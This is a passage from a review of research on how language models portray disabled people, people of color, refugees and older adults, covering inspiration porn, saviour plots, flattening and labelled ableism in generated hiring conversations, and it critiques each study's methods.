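| Word | Compared with Reddit | Compared with "a person" |
|---|---|---|
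| accessibility | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| challenges | 14.1 | 7.5 |
| proud | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| strength | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| resilience | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| journey | 10.4 | below the threshold |
| inspire | 4.4 | −4.2 |
| excited | 9.6 | −7.2 |
| gratitude | 4.7 | −7.5 |
| work | −7.4 | −3.7 |

The models used "inspire", "excited" and "gratitude" more when writing as an unspecified person than as a disabled person, so these words look like signs of inspiration porn only when the comparison is with Reddit. They used "journey" about equally in both cases. "Resilience" only just passes the threshold, as some words will by chance, so it is weak evidence that these models associate resilience with disability in particular. The evidence is much stronger for "challenges" and "proud", and reasonably good for "strength". "Overcome", "determined" and "victory" also pass.

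Bombieri and colleagues found the arc of challenge, growth and acceptance largely absent from the posts by "a person", which usually describe one pleasant day, with details such as a hike or avocado toast. In the posts by disabled writers, the writer has usually learned something. This may be the most important difference between the two sets.

Using a dictionary that links words to emotions, the researchers also found slightly less joy and more sadness in the disability posts from all three models. They think this reflects negative associations with disability in text from the web. Part of the difference may come from naming the condition, because the dictionary links "blindness", "palsy" and "depression" to emotions that are unlikely to be happy. A cheerful post by a blind person would then score as a little sadder just for using the word "blindness".

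Posts by disabled writers contained less about hiking, photography, travel, festivals, sourdough and careers than posts by "a person". Lack of space can't explain this, because the disability posts were about a third longer on average.

The words "work" and "career" were less common in the generated disability posts than in either the generated posts by "a person" or disabled people's real posts. The two gaps probably have different causes. Disabled Reddit users wrote about being unemployed, applying for jobs and getting fired, while the invented people without a named disability had professions and projects. The invented disabled people wrote less about having a career or being shut out of one.

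A flaw in one prompt affects about a sixth of this comparison. The prompt for "a person" named no disability, so it asked for experiences "related to your status" instead. This wording seems to have been unclear, because "status", "relevant" and "insert" are among the words that distinguish the resulting posts, which suggests that the models left blanks for the user to fill in. This might inflate a few differences, but it is unlikely to account for the mentions of hiking.

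The study also lacks real posts by people who aren't disabled. If their Reddit posts are just as gloomy, the models are equally too cheerful about everyone, but if their posts are mostly happy, the models misrepresent disabled people more. Bombieri and colleagues left this group out because people rarely mention that they aren't disabled, so their posts are hard to identify. Even a rough sample from general advice forums would have helped.

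### Problems with the comparison

People often post in a forum like r/disability because something has gone wrong. "Advice", "vent" and "rant" are among the words that distinguish the Reddit posts, although Bombieri and colleagues point out that these forums describe themselves as places to share experiences and make friends, and don't exist specifically for complaints. The researchers also kept only posts that mentioned the writer's disability, so they would have left out a deaf user's post that was only about football.

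The depression forum supplied 204 of the real posts, which could have skewed the comparison. But a rough estimate from the totals shows that even if all 204 showed signs of depression, so did about 36% of the posts from the other five forums. By the same reasoning, at least 44% of the posts from those five forums were negative. Without r/depression, the real posts might have been mostly positive, but they would still have been very different from the generated ones. The models also wrote as a depressed person in one post out of six, which is close to r/depression's share of the real posts.

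More seriously, the two groups were writing different kinds of text. The prompts asked for an introduction on social media, and people rarely bring up debt when introducing themselves to strangers. "Hello", "introduce" and "name" are among the most distinctive words in the generated posts, along with hashtags such as "DisabilityPride". These posts resemble what a disability advocate might publish on Instagram under their own name, and many real advocates write cheerfully there. A fairer test would compare generated introductions with real ones, or ask the models for a post to r/blind from someone who needs advice.

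The scoring is crude too. Bombieri and colleagues counted any post with a VADER score above 0.05 as positive, so in a 200-word post a hopeful last paragraph can outweigh an unhappy first one. The 99.7% figure therefore means that nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's posts contained more positive language than negative, though they may still have mentioned bad things. The depression classifier scores wording, which isn't a diagnosis, and its results might partly reflect the way people write on Reddit.

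The three models are also old, and newer ones have replaced them. The researchers ran a compressed version of Mixtral because their hardware was limited, and they warn that their results apply only to the versions they tested. The study was published in April 2026 and, like most research in this field, was out of date almost immediately.

These problems make the size of the gap unreliable, and some of the gap would disappear if the real posts were introductions too. But the problems don't explain why the models wrote about a career and a hobby for "a person" and about challenges and pride for a disabled person, because both sets of generated posts used nearly the same prompts and were scored the same way.

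### Post-training and the kinder answer

Bombieri and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models cheerful, but they did not test this. The best evidence for it comes from a study of survey questions, *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which defines benevolence bias as a tendency to choose the kinder, safer or more socially approved answer.

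They gave models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and had them answer as those people. The 406 questions came from two American surveys, the World Values Survey and an international study of risky decisions. For each question, the researchers ranked the $N$ possible answers from least to most benevolent. If $F_i$ is the share of simulated people who choose answer $i$, and $G_i$ is the share of real people who do, the bias is

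$$\text{bias} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{i}{N}\,(F_i - G_i)$$

The average bias across 18 models was small, at 0.027. On a question with four answers, a bias of about that size would result if one in ten simulated people chose an answer one step kinder than the real people did and the rest matched them ($0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.025$). The bias was larger for questions about harm (0.066) and for questions where people like to look good (0.059), which is equivalent to about a quarter of the simulated people choosing an answer one step kinder on such a four-answer question.

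To find the source of the bias, Li and colleagues compared base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet gone through post-training, with their post-trained versions. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models. Post-training increased the bias in four of them and slightly reduced it in the fifth. Each pair had the same initial training, so post-training must account for the difference in these models. Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that the bias comes from post-training, but they made this comparison in only one family and couldn't tell which part of post-training was responsible.

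Li and colleagues also tested whether models could play unpleasant people. They rewrote the profiles to describe people who were selfish, antisocial and tolerant of harm, and gave them to three models. The models' answers still never fell below the human average on questions about harm, helping others or looking good. If the same limit applies to fiction, a user who wants a bitter blind man who resents his neighbours may get a character who is kind underneath.

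Extending the survey results to social media posts is an inference, because Li and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. They note that a separate study is needed to test whether the same bias shapes free writing. They also didn't report results for disabled people. The average bias was practically zero in "emotional softening", the one of their six categories that sounds closest to the cheerful posts.

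GPT-4o-mini is an exception. It had the largest shift of any model in those results on three of the six categories, including emotional softening, and it wrote the most uniformly positive posts in the Reddit study. This could easily be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking whether models with a stronger benevolence bias also write happier disabled characters. Several newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored slightly below zero on emotional softening, so their posts might be less positive than those in the Reddit study. They still answered questions about harm more kindly than people do.

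The wording of the request also affected the bias, which was largest when the model answered as itself, smaller when it played a person, and smallest when it predicted which answer that person would choose. Bombieri's prompts all began by telling the model to imagine being someone. Asking instead what a blind person would probably post might produce a less positive result, though nobody seems to have tried it.

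The history of chatbots offers some indirect support for post-training as a cause. According to Bombieri and colleagues, a 2024 study by Rong Li and others found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more positively about disability than earlier models had. In tests with disabled people, one earlier chatbot produced sad and pitying stories, so training on web text doesn't seem to make cheerful disabled characters inevitable. But the models also differed in many other ways, including their size and the text they learned from.

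### Training text and flattened groups

Another explanation is that models learned these stories from people. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that a model asked to write as a blind person draws heavily on what others say about blind people. Blind people who write about immigration or cooking rarely begin by saying that they are blind, so a model can't connect most of their writing with blindness. The phrase "a blind person" appears mainly when blindness is the topic, and the writer is often sighted.

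Wang and colleagues compared answers from four language models with answers from 3,200 participants. The study covered 16 identities, including people with impaired vision and people with attention deficit disorders. People in each group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as though they belonged to the group. The researchers then checked which set the models' answers resembled more. The models included 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

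When the models were asked what life is like in America for someone with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision said themselves in 18 of 24 comparisons. Each comparison combined one model with one measure of similarity. For political questions, the figure was 27 of 48. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote that it couldn't fully see "the images of crowds at the border", although a blind person's opinion about immigration might have nothing to do with eyesight.

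The result extends beyond marginalized people. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the models' answers about being white were closer to outsiders' imitations than to what white people said about themselves, perhaps because white people seldom write about being white. This fits the explanation about who mentions an identity, but Wang and colleagues didn't examine the training text, so that explanation is still a hypothesis.

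The researchers also measured flattening, which means portraying a group's members as more alike in their opinions and experiences than they are. They collected 100 answers per group to each question, and the models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When they sorted the answers into five categories, for example by how difficult life seemed, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began producing nonsense before its opinions became as varied as people's.

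Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training on next-word prediction, which rewards a model for favouring the most likely words. If "blind" usually precedes a story about courage, then courage is a good guess every time, and a blind person who is bored by the whole subject rarely appears. Something similar could explain why so many of the generated people are called Alex. Next-word prediction seems to explain part of the flattening, but a model that predicted text perfectly would produce the bored blind person as often as the training text did, so some of the lost variety must come from elsewhere, possibly from post-training.

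One of the four models Wang and colleagues tested helps a little in separating the two causes, because its makers had removed moralizing answers and refusals from the examples they trained it on. Its answers were still flatter than people's, so training on moralizing answers and refusals isn't necessary for flattening. However, the model had still learned from example conversations, which makes it a poor substitute for a base model. Wang and colleagues also think OpenAI's post-training probably explains why the company's models gave especially uniform answers.

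The misportrayal and the flattening could also be bleak, since outsiders write about blindness as a tragedy too, and a model could give everyone the same sad story. The idea that disability is about challenges may come from the training text, while post-training may lead models to write that those challenges bring growth.

The product built around a model can also add to the effect, since a company can ask the model for a cheerful persona. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, studied Persona-L, a system that lets designers chat with an invented person who has Down syndrome. Its makers drew on real accounts and deliberately emphasized what people can do. People often describe those with Down syndrome as cheerful and affectionate while doubting that they belong in ordinary classrooms, so a pleasant tone is particularly likely to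 repeat a stereotype. After interviewing ten caregivers and professionals, Wu and colleagues concluded that stereotypes could enter through the training data, the design of the interface and the tone of the answers, though ten interviews can't show which of these matters most.

### Separating the two causes

Some studies that compare base models with post-trained ones on other tasks suggest that both causes matter. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measures how expert a model sounds when it writes as people of different races, genders and occupations. Post-training generally made everyone sound more expert, but the order of the groups stayed much the same. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), post-training made some effects of a persona stronger and others weaker, but the effects usually kept their direction. If inspiration narratives work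 the same way, post-training makes everyone sound happier, and the differences between a disabled person and "a person" were mostly there before it.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) shows that post-training can affect some groups differently from others, so it might do more than add the same cheerfulness to everyone. In 11 pairs of base and post-trained models, telling a base model to judge texts as a member of a group brought its judgments closer to those of real people in that group, whichever group it was. After post-training, the same instruction still brought judgments closer for white people and men, but moved them further away for Black people, Asian people and women. The task included rating how offensive a text was, which is very different from writing a life story.

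None of these studies covers disability. The obvious experiment is to give Bombieri's prompts to the base and post-trained versions of the same model, but a base model doesn't follow instructions well and would need the opening of a post to continue. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) deals with this problem by giving both versions of a model the same text to complete, then running the post-trained version again in its usual chat format. Comparing the two versions on the same text isolates the effect of post-training, and comparing the post-trained version's two runs isolates the effect of the format.

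To apply the test to disability, researchers would need generated posts by "a person" as well as posts by disabled people. If the base model's posts by disabled people already mentioned challenges more and work less, the difference would likely come from the training text. If the difference appeared only after post-training, developers would have introduced it and could probably remove it more easily. Anyone can download suitable pairs of base and post-trained models, so a small research team could run this experiment in a few days.

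## Who acts and who is helped in generated stories

In one story that Cheng and colleagues generated, Delilah Washington solves her own problem by outworking her racist colleagues to win a promotion. In many other generated stories, a character of color has a problem and a white character solves it. The plot determines who has the problem, who solves it, and who or what caused it.

### Half a million stories

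*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Each model answered each of 100 prompts 1,000 times. The prompts did not mention race and covered 50 everyday scenarios at school, at work and in relationships, with two versions of each scenario. In one version, no character depended on another, as in a story about "an American student who excels" in science class. In the other, one character relied on another, such as a struggling student whom a star student mentors.

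The team inferred characters' race from their first names, using the self-reported race of about 27 million Florida voters to calculate what share of people with each name belonged to each group. About 72% of the voters named Maria were Latine, so each Maria in a story added 0.72 to the count of Latine characters. The voter records had no separate categories for Middle Eastern and North African people or for Pacific Islanders, so the team estimated the shares for those groups from the nationalities of people with Wikipedia entries.

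In stories where nobody needed help, 71% to 84% of characters were white, depending on the model and setting. Characters of color were much more common in stories that required a struggling character. The table shows how often some names appeared in the school stories from all five models.

| Name | Group most associated with it | Students in stories without a mentor | Star students who mentor | Struggling students |
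|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Latine | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | Latine | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | Black | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | Black | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

The struggling student was named Maria in about 18% of the 75,000 mentoring stories, 37 times as often as the star student was. Real inequality in American schools is far too small to explain this gap. The name Amari is an exception to this pattern, but it appeared only in stories by PaLM 2.

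To compare whole groups, Shieh and colleagues calculated a subordination ratio:

$$\text{subordination ratio} = \frac{\text{group's share of characters who need help}}{\text{group's share of characters who give it}}$$

A ratio above 1 means a group's members receive help more often than they give it. The highest reported ratio is 1,308.6, for male Latine students in Claude 2.0's school stories. Ratios this large are unstable because there are so few helpers to divide by. Across all settings, for example, Claude 2.0 gave the name Juan to 1,380 characters who needed help and one who gave it, so one more helper named Juan would have halved the ratio for that name.

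The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The team calculated ratios for every combination of model, setting, gender and race that had enough characters. Characters of color were the ones who needed help in 104 of 120 combinations, compared with 1 of 30 for white characters.

The method works poorly for people whose names don't suggest one group. Many Black Americans have names like John or Sarah, so the method would count a story about one of them mostly as a story about a white person. The results are also old. *Nature Communications* published a version of the study in 2026, but the stories date from August to November 2023, and companies have since replaced all five models.

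### Rescue plots

Half of the prompts required one character to depend on another, so rescues in the stories are unsurprising. But the models selected which characters were rescued and supplied the other details about them.

One prompt was for a story about a social worker who finds community resources for a client in need. In Claude 2.0's story, the client is Jamal, a father of three who has lost his job and can't feed his family. Sara, the social worker, gets groceries from a food bank, signs the children up for free summer meals and arranges a payment plan with the power company. Jamal is amazed by her persistence, and Sara replies, "Helping people is my calling."

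Shieh and colleagues see this as an example of the white saviour stereotype, in which a kind white person rescues people of color who can't save themselves. They point out that Jamal never tries to help himself and that his desperation mainly shows how good Sara is. In the work stories, 154 characters named Jamal needed help and only two had any other role.

However, a hundred-word story about a social worker will naturally focus on the social worker, so John might have been just as passive as Jamal. Nearly 2,900 Johns needed help in the work stories, but the researchers don't report comparing how the models portrayed them. Their evidence that models choose people of color for these roles is therefore much stronger than their evidence that models portray them worse in those roles.

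It is also unclear how common the saviour plot is. Two of the researchers looked for stereotypes in only 24 stories and initially agreed on 75% of their judgments. For a few rare groups, they could check every story. The word "Inuit" appeared in 13 stories, 12 of which were about a sick patient. In one of these, by GPT-4, an elder in a remote Alaskan village never speaks, and the elder's "grateful smile" is the doctor's reward for a hard night's work.

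The characters who need help in these stories are closer to the victim in the "pity/heroism dichotomy" than to the resilient, strong Black woman at the mirror. GPT-4 produced both kinds of character. It wrote the persona at the mirror, and in Shieh's stories it used the name Jamal for 54 characters who needed help and one who provided it. An audit that looked only for excessive praise would miss the characters written as needing help.

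### A real barrier and a personal solution

Shieh and colleagues also argue that the stories make individuals responsible for inequality. In a PaLM 2 story, Priya, a new employee from India, has to "adjust to the American work culture", while the company doesn't have to adjust to anything.

Other stories describe a barrier outside the person. In one by GPT-4, the last doctor in a small Arkansas town finds a homeless veteran who is "poverty-stricken without insurance" and has put up with his pain in silence. The doctor kneels in the dirt and treats him. The story ends by calling the doctor "an unsung hero".

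The veteran's lack of insurance is a real barrier and helps explain his pain. But he is still uninsured at the end, and nobody asks why, or why the town has only one doctor left. The story presents one man's compassion as the answer, though it won't fix the problem for the next patient.

Another GPT-4 story is closer to an overcoming narrative. Pierre has just moved from Haiti and is lost in math class. After a term of tutoring from a star student called Bella, Pierre aces the final exam and learns that "with courage and guidance, no hurdle is insurmountable". This lesson implies that anyone who failed the exam lacked courage or guidance, and the story ends happily without the school having to provide any support for students who arrive from abroad.

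One way to tell whether a story puts responsibility on an individual is to check whether the person or institution that could remove the barrier does anything. By this test, some of the generated stories are better than the researchers' criticism suggests. In one, a social worker named Alice, whose clients are mostly Navajo, fights an "indifferent bureaucracy" and wins funding for addiction services. Alice is still the hero and her clients do nothing, but the story identifies an institution that was failing them, and that institution changes what it does.

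The prompts limited stories to 100 words, which partly excuses leaving out causes, but a cause can be given in as few as four words, such as "after the clinic closed."

### Foreign patients and American doctors

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a nationality other than American. They found 8,919 in the dependent role and 145 in the powerful one, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. More than half of the characters from a group of eight countries, including Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Syria, were patients of an American doctor. Characters from France, Japan and Brazil were more often friends or romantic partners.

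In a GPT-4 story, an American nurse named Susan saves a child in Afghanistan who has shrapnel in his chest. The story ends, "Tonight, Susan had won her own war." The child has no name, and the story leaves out who fired the shell. Malkki criticized charity photographs of refugees for the same omissions.

The 61.5 ratio is partly due to the prompts, which all described the main character as American. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had a newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano, write 292,500 stories in which the powerful character came from each of 195 countries. Only 172 stories gave a second character a different nationality, and in all of them that character was the dependent one. Prompts about an American produced 21 of the 172, while the other countries averaged fewer than one each. This suggests that models are especially likely to add a dependent foreign character when the main character is American,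 although 21 stories is a small number.

The change of model may also have reduced the problem. A dependent foreign character appeared in 1.4% of GPT-4.1 Nano's stories about Americans, compared with about 3.6% of the older stories that had a dependent role. Nguyen and colleagues think the change made little difference, but they use an older rate of 1.8%, which includes the half of the older stories that had no dependent role.

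### Refugees and poor communities

Very little research directly examines how models write about refugees. *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers* (Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar, 2024) provides evidence from pictures and short answers rather than stories. The researchers asked GPT-4o ten times to imagine a refugee family new to Canada, draw them, and state their background, their biggest barrier to integration and the parents' education. They then made the same request ten times about an immigrant family.

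All ten refugee families were Middle Eastern and Muslim. Language was the biggest barrier in all 20 answers, about refugees and immigrants alike. Nejadgholi and colleagues object that this puts the whole burden of integration on newcomers and ignores what the host community has to do. They add that Canada often selects people who already speak English or French.

Their objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The prompt asked for a single barrier, and language is a sensible answer for many refugees, since Canada doesn't select them for their English or French. A language barrier can also be a reason for the government to pay for classes and interpreters. A more revealing test would be to ask the model what should happen next and count how often its answer requires an employer, a landlord or a ministry to act.

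The closest thing to a refugee story in Shieh's paper is about Ahmed, who has recently come to America from an unnamed "war-torn country". A star student named Samantha teaches him about nutrition and self-care, and his mind, which the war had clouded, begins to open. Ahmed is a grateful pupil rather than a noble or especially resilient figure, though the prompt had asked for a struggling student. The role-play study by Bashardoust and colleagues doesn't help here, because it didn't analyse how the model portrayed refugees.

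These portrayals could soon have practical consequences. In October 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced it had completed a pilot in which immigration officers practised interviews with AI-generated refugees. Nguyen and colleagues worry that such characters could teach officers false ideas about which immigrants are worthy. An officer who has practised on tearful, grateful refugees might distrust a real applicant who is calm or angry.

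There is even less evidence on poverty. Shieh and colleagues print a few stories about homeless or rural characters as examples, but they didn't measure social class. *Insidious by Design* (2026) looks at what chatbots write about people with different South African names, including whether the stories take place in townships, the areas to which apartheid governments confined Black residents. Three chatbots gave the character Jo-Anne Mitchell warm, hopeful stories about home life. Race and class are so closely connected in South Africa that comparing names can't separate their effects. None of these studies had a model write a charity appeal, an obvious place to look for portrayals of poor people as having nothing but their dignity.

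*TALES* (2025), a study of Indian identities, offers one way to fill these gaps. Researchers categorized cultural misrepresentations with help from people in the communities concerned. Community members then marked more than 2,900 passages in 540 generated stories as examples. Refugees could do the same with stories about refugees, and would probably notice errors about camps and asylum interviews that a university researcher would miss.

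### "Despite her age"

*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a study of ageing, provides a more systematic way to analyse plots. The researchers generated 594 stories with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts covered 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking and making friends, and each asked for a story "for" an older adult, a younger adult or just a person.

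The title comes from a Llama story about a woman who wants to change her career. The phrase "despite her age" makes an ordinary wish for a new job seem remarkable, because it implies that older women don't want one. The first profile of Joan Petrie starts similarly, with "Despite being confined to a wheelchair". In a GPT-5 story, an older woman learns to give presentations "without apologizing for her age", which implies that she might have had something to apologize for.

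Sojib and colleagues distinguish hostile ageism, or treating older people as a burden, from benevolent ageism, or treating them warmly while assuming they are less capable. They use benevolent ageism to interpret scenes in which others make decisions for an older person. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's house, telling him "It's for your safety, Dad." In another, an automated refrigerator locks the protein drawer for its owner's protection. Not every such story presents the interference favorably, since one protagonist feels like "a guest in her own life". The researchers did not score the stories for either kind of ageism or count phrases like "despite her age".

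Claude Opus 5.5 read each story without information about which model or prompt had produced it. It recorded whether the protagonist, someone else or both had solved the main problem, and whether any helper was older or younger.

| | Younger adult | "A person" | Older adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist solves the problem, all models | 57% | 68% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 68% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 59% | 47% |
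| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 76% | 33% |

The overall difference between older and younger protagonists was not statistically significant, and nearly all of it came from Llama. But in stories from all three models, older protagonists got more help from another generation than younger ones did. A younger character helped the protagonist in 55% of the stories about older adults, while an older character helped in 30% of those about younger adults. Older protagonists seldom got help from people their own age (8%).

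The study has some weaknesses. A story "for an older adult" could mean one written for an older reader, and the researchers didn't check Claude's coding against independent human judgments. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur, so its stories may be less varied than their number suggests.

This method would work well for disability and poverty, with some changes. Suppose a model writes a story about a blind woman whose banking app doesn't work with her screen reader, which reads text aloud. She might master the app through determination, her sighted grandson might do her banking for her, or she might complain and the bank might fix the app. Under Sojib's coding, the first ending could count as the protagonist's success and the last as mainly someone else's solution, even though only the last removes the barrier. Researchers should therefore record institutions separately from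 personal helpers, and note who made the decisions and whether the barrier remained at the end. They should also record whether helpers are disabled themselves, since blind people often learn about technology from other blind people.

### Uplift that every character gets

Some of the uplift in these stories has nothing to do with marginalized people. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The 11,800 stories have largely the same plot. The main character lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and brings everyone together with a community event.

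In the typical American story, a woman comes home from a stressful job in the city, organises an event that helps the town cope with a drought or a property developer, and decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories, the heroine gets advice from forest spirits before she acts. In one story generated for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until someone organises a festival. Rettberg and Wigers report that the stories sanitise real conflicts and contain almost no romance.

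A happy ending is therefore weak evidence that a model is treating a disabled or poor character differently. So is a personal solution to a public problem, because the American woman also responds to a drought with a festival. The study covers one model, and asking for a "Norwegian story" is likely to produce folklore. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the most uniformly positive posts in Bombieri's study of disability, so its general tendency toward harmony probably explains some of their positivity.

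Shieh's prompts were the same whether the models chose Sarah or Maria, so a general preference for happy endings can't explain why they made Maria the struggling character 13,580 times. This is the best evidence of a difference specific to marginalized characters, although it comes from models that are now three years old.

Another difference is that the character's identity becomes the obstacle. The woman who returns to her home town has a problem with a developer, whereas Margaret's obstacle is her age. Bombieri and colleagues found something similar in the disability posts, where words such as "proud" and "victory" appeared near words for negative emotions. The evidence for this difference comes mostly from researchers' close reading, so nobody knows how often it occurs.

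Researchers could run an easy first test on refugee stories by asking a current model for 50 "Syrian stories" and 50 "Syrian refugee stories" and comparing the plots. If both sets end with a festival, the harmonious ending is not specific to refugee stories. They could then count how often the refugee organises the festival and how often the neighbours hold it for her.

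## Labelled harms in generated hiring conversations

To measure how often models write a particular narrative, researchers have to define it, check every text for it, and confirm that different people find it in the same places. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) did this in *ABLEIST* with 2,820 generated conversations in which two managers discuss a job candidate. They measured inspiration porn more directly than word counts or sentiment scores can, but many of their figures depend on how broadly they defined harm.

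### Two managers and a candidate

The researchers prompted each model to act as a recruiting tool and present its thinking as "an elaborate back-and-forth discussion" between two hiring managers, ending with the candidate's probability of success. Every candidate was 35 and had five years' experience as either a schoolteacher or a software developer. The profile otherwise contained only a name and the identities being tested.

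Of the 47 profiles, 42 described someone who was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy. Most of these also gave a gender (man, woman or transgender), a nationality (Indian or American, for a job in the United States) or a caste, and some gave both gender and caste. Caste is a system of hereditary rank in South Asia. The profiles for jobs in India used Brahmins, traditionally the highest group, and Dalits, traditionally the lowest, whom other castes long treated as untouchable. Four more profiles gave a nationality or caste but no disability. The remaining profile, the baseline, gave no gender, nationality or caste and listed the candidate's disability as "none".

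GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B each wrote five conversations for every combination of profile and job, for a total of 60 per profile across the six models. Newer models have since surpassed all six.

### The eight labels

The researchers drew their labels from disability studies and research on race. Each label is either present or absent in a conversation, and a conversation can have several. The last column gives the share of conversations with each label, averaged across the six models.

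| Label | What it marks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Assuming what candidates can't do from the name of their disability | 90% |
| Infantilization | Treating the candidate as incapable or dependent | 71% |
| Technoableism | Presenting technology as a fix for the candidate's limitations | 92% |
| Anticipated ableism | Worrying about how clients, parents or others will react to the disability | 82% |
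| Ability saviorism | Assuming the candidate needs help and offering it | 90% |
| Inspiration porn | Admiring the candidate solely because of identity | 46% |
| Superhumanization | Crediting the candidate with extraordinary skill, talent or resilience because of identity | 66% |
| Tokenism | Valuing the candidate for meeting diversity goals | 65% |

In a conversation generated by GPT-4.1, a manager says that a candidate's background "could be inspiring for students", which is an example of inspiration porn. A manager in a Gemini conversation says that autistic people often have "intense focus" and a gift for recognizing patterns. This is an example of superhumanization, the label closest to a resilience narrative because its definition includes resilience. In an example of tokenism, another manager generated by Gemini says that hiring a disabled person "could significantly enhance our company's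 diversity and inclusion".

None of these remarks is about how well the candidate teaches or writes software.

### How people and GPT-5 applied the labels

Four people with experience of disability, two of whom had faced ableism in India, reviewed the definitions and tried them on five conversations each. Three of the researchers then labelled 60 conversations in three rounds of 20, discussing their disagreements after each round. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

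$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the labellers disagreed, and $D_e$ is how much they would have disagreed if they had assigned the labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Overall agreement rose from 0.366 in the first round to 0.655 in the second and 0.71 in the third. For inspiration porn it rose from 0.590 to 0.924, and for superhumanization from 0.041, barely better than chance, to 0.666. Three people who had helped write the definition of superhumanization couldn't at first agree on where it appeared. The later figures show that they learned to apply the labels alike, but not that other readers would. Inspiration porn was easier to recognize, which makes its figures more trustworthy.

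The researchers labelled more conversations, bringing the total to 165. They used these to test five models as labellers, and GPT-5-chat did best. More reasoning often made the other GPT-5 models worse labellers. On 60 conversations the researchers had set aside, GPT-5-chat matched the human label 90% of the time for inspiration porn, 85% for tokenism and 78% for superhumanization. It then labelled the remaining 2,655 conversations.

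The published error rates imply that GPT-5-chat labelled 58 of the 160 test conversations as containing inspiration porn, while people labelled 48. If it overcounted similarly in the remaining conversations, the true share is somewhat below 46%, though still substantial.

### Praise in six models

Phutane and colleagues report that 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates had at least one of the eight labels, compared with 43.3% at baseline. The table shows how common five of the labels were in each model's conversations.

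| Model | Inspiration porn | Tokenism | Superhumanization | Infantilization | Anticipated ableism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 84% | 73% | 59% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51% | 64% | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 82% | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 45% | 50% | 66% | 81% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 69% | 76% | 34% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 41% | 51% | 85% | 91% |

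The managers Llama generated praised candidates for their identity least often and worried most about how others would react to them. GPT-4.1's managers used inspiration porn and tokenism more than any other model's, but treated candidates as incapable less often than most. A developer who only tried to reduce inspiration porn could therefore end up with a model like Llama, which would be little better for a blind applicant.

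The paper also reports that inspiration porn, tokenism and anticipated ableism were 40 to 58 times as frequent when the candidate was disabled. These multiples are much less reliable than the percentages. A label can't appear in more than 100% of conversations, so multiples this large mean that at most one of the 60 baseline conversations had each label. Even one is too many for tokenism, because 58 times that share would be 97%, which couldn't have risen by a further 51% when the researchers added gender and caste, as they say it did. The baseline count for tokenism was probably zero, in which case no multiple is meaningful. The low baseline still suggests that GPT-5-chat rarely applies the tokenism or inspiration porn labels when nobody in the conversation is disabled.

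### Inspiring teachers and exceptional programmers

Conversations about candidates for teaching jobs contained more inspiration porn than those about candidates for software development jobs (effect size 0.42). They also contained more tokenism, infantilization and superhumanization, but those differences were smaller (0.19, 0.13 and 0.11). In one conversation generated by Gemini, a manager says of a blind teacher, "imagine the powerful message it sends to our students about diversity".

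A likely reason is that teachers work in front of students they might inspire, like the boy who expected a speech from Stella Young, while few people besides colleagues see a programmer at work.

Praise also varied with the disability. Conversations about autistic candidates contained more superhumanization but less inspiration porn than those about blind candidates or candidates with cerebral palsy. In Gemini's conversations, an autistic teacher had "encyclopedic knowledge" and an autistic engineer wrote "bug-free code". An employer who believed such claims could be disappointed when an autistic applicant made ordinary mistakes.

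Conversations about blind candidates contained the most technoableism. In conversations from all six models, a manager mentioned screen readers and Braille displays, often to reassure the other manager that a blind person could do as well as anyone else.

### When caste and gender are added

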